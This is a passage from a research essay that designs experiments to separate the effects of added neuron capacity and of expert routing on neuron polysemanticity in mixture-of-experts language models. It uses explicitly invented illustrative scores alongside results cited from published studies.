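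Yang and colleagues measured the neurons more directly in chess experiments that included two versions of Monet. These scored 0.312 and 0.283 on coverage, below the dense model's 0.356, and also did worse on reconstruction. Yang and colleagues suspect that the experts can't act independently because the router scores them through shared components. Another possible explanation is that Monet has a router but few extra neurons, in which case its low scores would suggest that routing alone does little to make neurons less polysemantic. The models were matched on active parameters, and the paper doesn't give the number of neurons in each, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

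## A design that estimates the two effects separately

A complete experiment needs the narrow dense model, the wide dense control and the MoE, plus a half-size MoE to test whether the routing effect depends on the number of neurons. Wael's recipe is a convenient base because each run took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Four models and two effects

All four models have four layers and a residual width of 256, like Wael's MoE, and train with the same settings on the same 426 million tokens of TinyStories. Embeddings, attention and the other shared parts account for about 8.5 million parameters in each model. The scores below are invented. They represent average polysemanticity on a scale from 0 to 1, measured on the same tokens and with equal numbers of candidate neurons.

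| Model | Neurons per layer | Neurons run per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 2,048 | 2,048 | 14.8 million | 14.8 million | 0.60 |
| Wide dense control | 4,096 | 4,096 | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 0.48 |
| MoE, 2 of 4 experts of 1,024 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 0.45 |
| Half-size MoE, 2 of 4 experts of 512 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 14.8 million | 11.6 million | 0.52 |

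The capacity effect is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, and the routing effect is 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03. A researcher who trained only the narrow dense model and the full-size MoE would see a difference of 0.15 and might credit the router with all of it, although four fifths came from the extra neurons. The same difference of 0.15 is compatible with very different explanations, depending on the score of the missing control:

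| Wide control's score | Capacity effect | Routing effect | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.10 | Extra neurons help, and routing undoes part of the gain |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | Extra neurons explain the whole difference |
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Both contribute about equally |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | Routing explains the whole difference |
| 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.20 | Extra neurons alone do harm, and routing more than makes up for it |

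The half-size MoE has as many neurons as the narrow dense model, so comparing them gives a second estimate of the routing effect, 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. In this invented example, routing helps less in the larger layer. That could happen if routing helps most when neurons are scarce, as it seemed to in the toy autoencoders when dimensions were scarce.

When the two estimates differ, the split between capacity and routing depends on the order of the changes. Widening the dense model and then adding a router gives 0.12 for capacity and 0.03 for routing. Adding the router first and then widening gives 0.08 for routing and 0.07 for capacity. Routing accounts for a fifth of the total in the first order and just over half in the second. No single percentage describes its contribution, so a paper should report both estimates.

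The half-size MoE keeps the number of experts and the active fraction but halves the width of each expert. Using two experts of 1,024 neurons, with one active per token, would keep the expert width, but the model could then no longer combine features from two experts for the same token.

Both MoEs run half of their experts, while the released models discussed earlier run between a sixteenth and a quarter. The wide control also works for sparser MoEs with 4,096 neurons per layer. With 16 experts of 256 neurons, running eight would show the effect of smaller experts at the same active fraction, and running two instead would show the effect of sparser routing.

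Wael's MoE has two extra terms in its training loss, a load-balancing term and the router z-loss, which discourages large router scores. In a shorter test, the z-loss left the validation loss almost unchanged (2.1619 with it and 2.1618 without), so dropping it would remove one difference between the MoE and the dense models. The balancing term has to stay, because without it Wael's router also favoured a single expert.

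Researchers should also score each layer separately. In one of Wael's runs, the entropy of the router's probabilities fell from 1.24 in the first layer to 0.94 in the last. A router that gave every expert equal probability would have an entropy of 1.39. Because the probabilities were more concentrated in later layers, the routing effect may be larger there, and an average over layers could hide that difference.

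### Fixed routing rules

A learned router divides the neurons into blocks, runs only some blocks, and chooses them by what the token is and where it occurs. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a lookup table, or hash, fixed before training. The table sends every occurrence of a given token to the same expert, so the model still runs only some blocks, but the choice doesn't depend on where the token occurs. They trained transformers with 11 decoder layers on Reddit discussions, gave one layer 64 experts, and ran one expert per token.

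| Rule for choosing the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense baseline) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Token, with a balanced table | 23.16 |
| Token, with a random table | 23.22 |
| Token, with similar tokens in the same expert | 23.90 |
| Token, with similar tokens in different experts | 23.17 |
| Position in the sequence | 25.07 |

The fixed tables predicted text better than the learned router did, but later studies found the opposite. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, hash routing, fixed random routing and routing to a single expert were 1.1 to 2.2 perplexity points worse, with one run of each. *Self-Routing* (2026), whose method takes expert scores directly from the hidden state without a learned router, found random routing substantially worse in a GPT-2 model. In the same paper, a fixed random projection left more experts inactive than its own method did.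 A hash control therefore needs a balanced table, or unused experts will reduce the number of useful neurons.

With four experts, there are six possible pairs. One hash control would assign each token in the vocabulary to a pair, so that every pair handles about the same amount of text, and give both experts a weight of 0.5. Each expert belongs to three of the six pairs and so receives about half the tokens, as in the MoE with a learned router. Another control would assign the pairs by position, which gives every expert roughly the same mixture of text. The scores are again invented:

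| Model with 4,096 neurons per layer | Invented score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Wide dense control | 0.48 | – |
| Experts chosen by position | 0.54 | 0.06 more polysemantic |
| Experts chosen by token | 0.49 | 0.05 less polysemantic |
| Experts chosen by a learned router | 0.45 | 0.04 less polysemantic |

In this example, the changes add up to the small routing effect of 0.03 because two larger effects nearly cancel. Choosing by position shows the harm from dividing the neurons without regard to content, since every expert needs its own copy of most features. This fits the perplexities of Roller and colleagues, whose position-based model had 64 times as many neurons in one layer as the dense baseline but predicted no better. Choosing by token then filters what each neuron receives. The last step adds context and a learned grouping, but it also adds gate weights that vary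 from token to token, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of context and grouping.

Two more tables could test whether it matters which tokens are grouped together. One would put similar tokens in the same expert, and the other would spread them across experts. Roller and colleagues found that spreading them out gave better predictions, and suggest that similar tokens need separate weights because telling them apart requires the finest distinctions. If neurons were less polysemantic when similar tokens shared an expert, the grouping that made neurons cleaner would also make predictions worse.

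### Selecting single neurons

A variant of the wide dense control could keep only its 2,048 largest activations on each token and set the others to zero. This limits the number of active neurons without dividing them into experts. If the variant scored as well as the MoE, the limit alone would be enough to explain the routing effect. If it scored no better than the original control, the explanation would have to involve the grouping of neurons into experts or the way the router chooses experts.

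Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained transformers with this rule from the start. In T5, a family of text models whose base version has 3,072 neurons per layer, keeping 64 activations came close to the accuracy of the ordinary models. For gated layers, *SGA-Sparse* (2026) multiplies the vector h by a mask of zeros and ones that keeps k of the n neurons, and defines sparsity as 1 − k/n. Keeping 2,048 of 4,096 neurons gives a sparsity of 0.5.

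Like the neuron mask of Csordás and colleagues, this control saves little compute. *SGA-Sparse* and *Spark Transformer* (2025) choose neurons before computing everything, the first using earlier signals within the layer and the second using a predictor that takes little compute. A control doesn't need these shortcuts, which could introduce errors. The experiment should report the control's loss, because Jermyn and colleagues found that their naive attempts to use sparsity to reduce the compute needed for extra neurons substantially degraded performance.

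The limit of 2,048 may have no effect, because wide dense layers are often sparsely active already. Li, You and colleagues found that about half of T5-Base's neurons had non-zero activations at the start of training, but only 2.7% did at the end, or about 83 of the 3,072 in a layer. Which neurons were active varied with the input. In the first layer, every neuron was active on some inputs, but about 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of them. Widening the layers lowered the share of active neurons but raised their number.

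If 5% of the neurons in the wide dense control had non-zero activations on a typical token, about 205 would be active, and keeping the largest 2,048 activations would usually change nothing. An MoE that runs 2,048 neurons restricts which neurons can fire on such a token, but not how many. The experiment should therefore also include smaller limits, such as 512 and 128.

Those figures come from layers with ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) reports similar sparsity for squared ReLU, with 82% zeros in a model of 162 million parameters and 93% in one of 8 billion. SwiGLU layers have almost no exact zeros, so their sparsity depends on how many small activations can be dropped without harming the model. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues keep the fewest neurons whose absolute activations add up to at least a fraction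 p of the layer's total. With activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and p = 0.9, the rule keeps three neurons and drops two, a sparsity of 40%.

Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model retains at least 99% of its accuracy. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, it was generally higher for the entries of h than for the layer's input or gate, and it tended to be higher in larger models. The same test on the wide dense control, with loss in place of accuracy, would show which limits on the number of neurons are worth trying.

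The activation function must be the same in every model. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch with ReLU, GELU and SiLU (Swish). Performance was similar, but ReLU gave much sparser activations, so a change in activation function could affect polysemanticity with little effect on the loss. Repeating the experiment with ReLU would test whether routing matters less when activations are already sparse.

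### Running every expert during training

Routing could make neurons less polysemantic because they learn only from selected tokens, or because they respond only to selected tokens after training. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces this selection only after training. All experts run during training, each weighted by the router's probability, and only those with the highest scores run afterwards. An extra loss term encourages the router to favour a few experts for each token while using all of them equally overall.

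In the four-expert design, such a model would run all four experts in training and two afterwards. Researchers could score the trained model with four experts running and again with two. Its weights would be identical in both tests, so the difference in scores would measure the effect of the filter alone. A standard MoE doesn't allow this comparison, because it never trained with all its experts running. Comparing the densely trained model with the standard MoE, both with two experts running, would then show what selection during training adds.

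The separation is only partial. The training signal that reaches an expert's output is multiplied by the expert's weight, so it is 25 times stronger at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.02. The densely trained experts therefore still learn mostly from the tokens for which the router gives them high weights. Because the weights vary, this model also can't replace the wide dense control. Pan and colleagues divided attention into experts too, which a test of feed-forward neurons should avoid.

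### Equal tokens, compute or loss

Training every model on the same tokens gives the clearest estimate, because only the architecture differs. But the wide control has 21.1 million active parameters and the MoE has 14.8 million, so the wide control uses about 1.4 times as much compute. Equalising compute would mean stopping the wide control's training after about 300 million tokens. That comparison would help someone with a fixed compute budget choose an architecture, but the estimated routing effect would include the effect of the MoE's extra training text.

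Comparing the models at equal loss seems fairer, since one may have cleaner neurons only because it represents fewer features. Suppose the MoE ends at a loss of 1.58 and the wide control at 1.56. The control reached 1.58 earlier in training, when it represented fewer features and scored 0.46 instead of 0.48. Against that checkpoint, the routing effect is 0.01 instead of 0.03.

The missing 0.02 may still be an effect of routing. If routing makes the MoE represent fewer features, its loss rises and fewer features share its neurons. Matching the loss removes this part of the routing effect. Similarly, if extra neurons lead a dense model to learn new features, comparing the wide and narrow models at equal loss removes part of the capacity effect.

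Matching on loss can also introduce a difference in training, because the earlier checkpoint has seen fewer tokens. If its neurons had not yet become selective, it might score 0.52, and the estimated routing effect would rise to 0.07. The main estimate should therefore compare models trained on the same number of tokens. Researchers can plot polysemanticity against loss throughout training to see how much the estimate depends on matching by tokens rather than loss. They can also test whether the MoE represents fewer concepts by probing many neurons together for a long list of concepts and checking whether both models encode the same ones.

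### Seeds and uncertainty

Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds. Wael's three runs of each model varied little in loss, with standard deviations between 0.0012 and 0.0025, but polysemanticity could vary more. If its standard deviation between runs were 0.02, three runs of each model would give a routing effect of 0.03 a 95% confidence interval from about −0.015 to 0.075, which includes zero. With ten runs, the interval would be 0.011 to 0.049. Ten runs of the four main models would take about 15 days on Wael's graphics card. Scoring more neurons in one run can't replace additional runs, because it doesn't measure how much polysemanticity varies between runs.

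The two effects also share a source of error, because both are calculated from the wide control's score. If its runs happened to average 0.50 instead of 0.48, the capacity effect would fall from 0.12 to 0.10 and the routing effect would rise from 0.03 to 0.05. It therefore makes sense to train the wide control more times than the other models. Starting the MoE's experts from the same initial weights as the corresponding blocks of the wide control, and training both models on the text in the same order, might also reduce the noise. Because the learning rate affected polysemanticity in toy networks, researchers should also repeat the comparison at a second learning rate.

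A wide interval that includes zero doesn't show that routing has no effect. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* tested for equivalence, with a margin of one perplexity point. This test finds equivalence only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. A study of polysemanticity could set a margin of 0.02 before training. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the estimated routing effect would have to be within about 0.004 of zero to count as negligible.

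### Models that already exist

*Dense Training, Sparse Inference* includes a pair of models that isolates the routing effect. One is a dense model with about one billion parameters, and the other is a standard MoE whose total parameter count differs by less than 3%. Both have 24 layers, a residual width of 2,048 and 8,192 neurons per layer, and both were trained on 30 billion tokens. The MoE divides the neurons into eight experts and runs two of them. Pan and colleagues report perplexities of 20.48 for the dense model and 21.09 for the MoE, but do not examine the neurons. Anyone with both checkpoints could measure the routing effect by probing them. Estimating the capacity effect would require one more dense model, with 2,048 neurons per layer.

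The matched pair that Muennighoff and colleagues trained lacks only the wide dense control, which would have 65,536 neurons per layer.

*FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) released seven MoEs with between 38 million and 1.7 billion active parameters, along with the code, data, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. It lists OLMoE as equally open but available in only one size. Each FLAME-MoE layer has 64 experts and runs eight, two of them shared. Researchers should score the shared experts separately, since the router never selects them.

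The dense baselines in that study don't supply the models this design still needs, because Kang and colleagues matched each one to an MoE in training compute but took its shape from another model family. For example, the smallest MoE has 38 million active parameters, while its dense baseline has 77 million.

Training the missing controls would take little compute at the smallest model size. That MoE has nine layers and a residual width of 256. Each layer after the first has 64 experts of 176 neurons, or 11,264 neurons in total, of which 1,408 run on each token. The two dense controls would keep the first layer unchanged and have 1,408 and 11,264 neurons, respectively, in each of the other eight layers. The MoE took 5.7 hours to train on an H100 GPU. The wide control would need about 2.6 times as much compute, or roughly 15 hours at the same efficiency. The suite contains only one run at this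 size, so an estimate with an error range would also require training the MoE again with new seeds.
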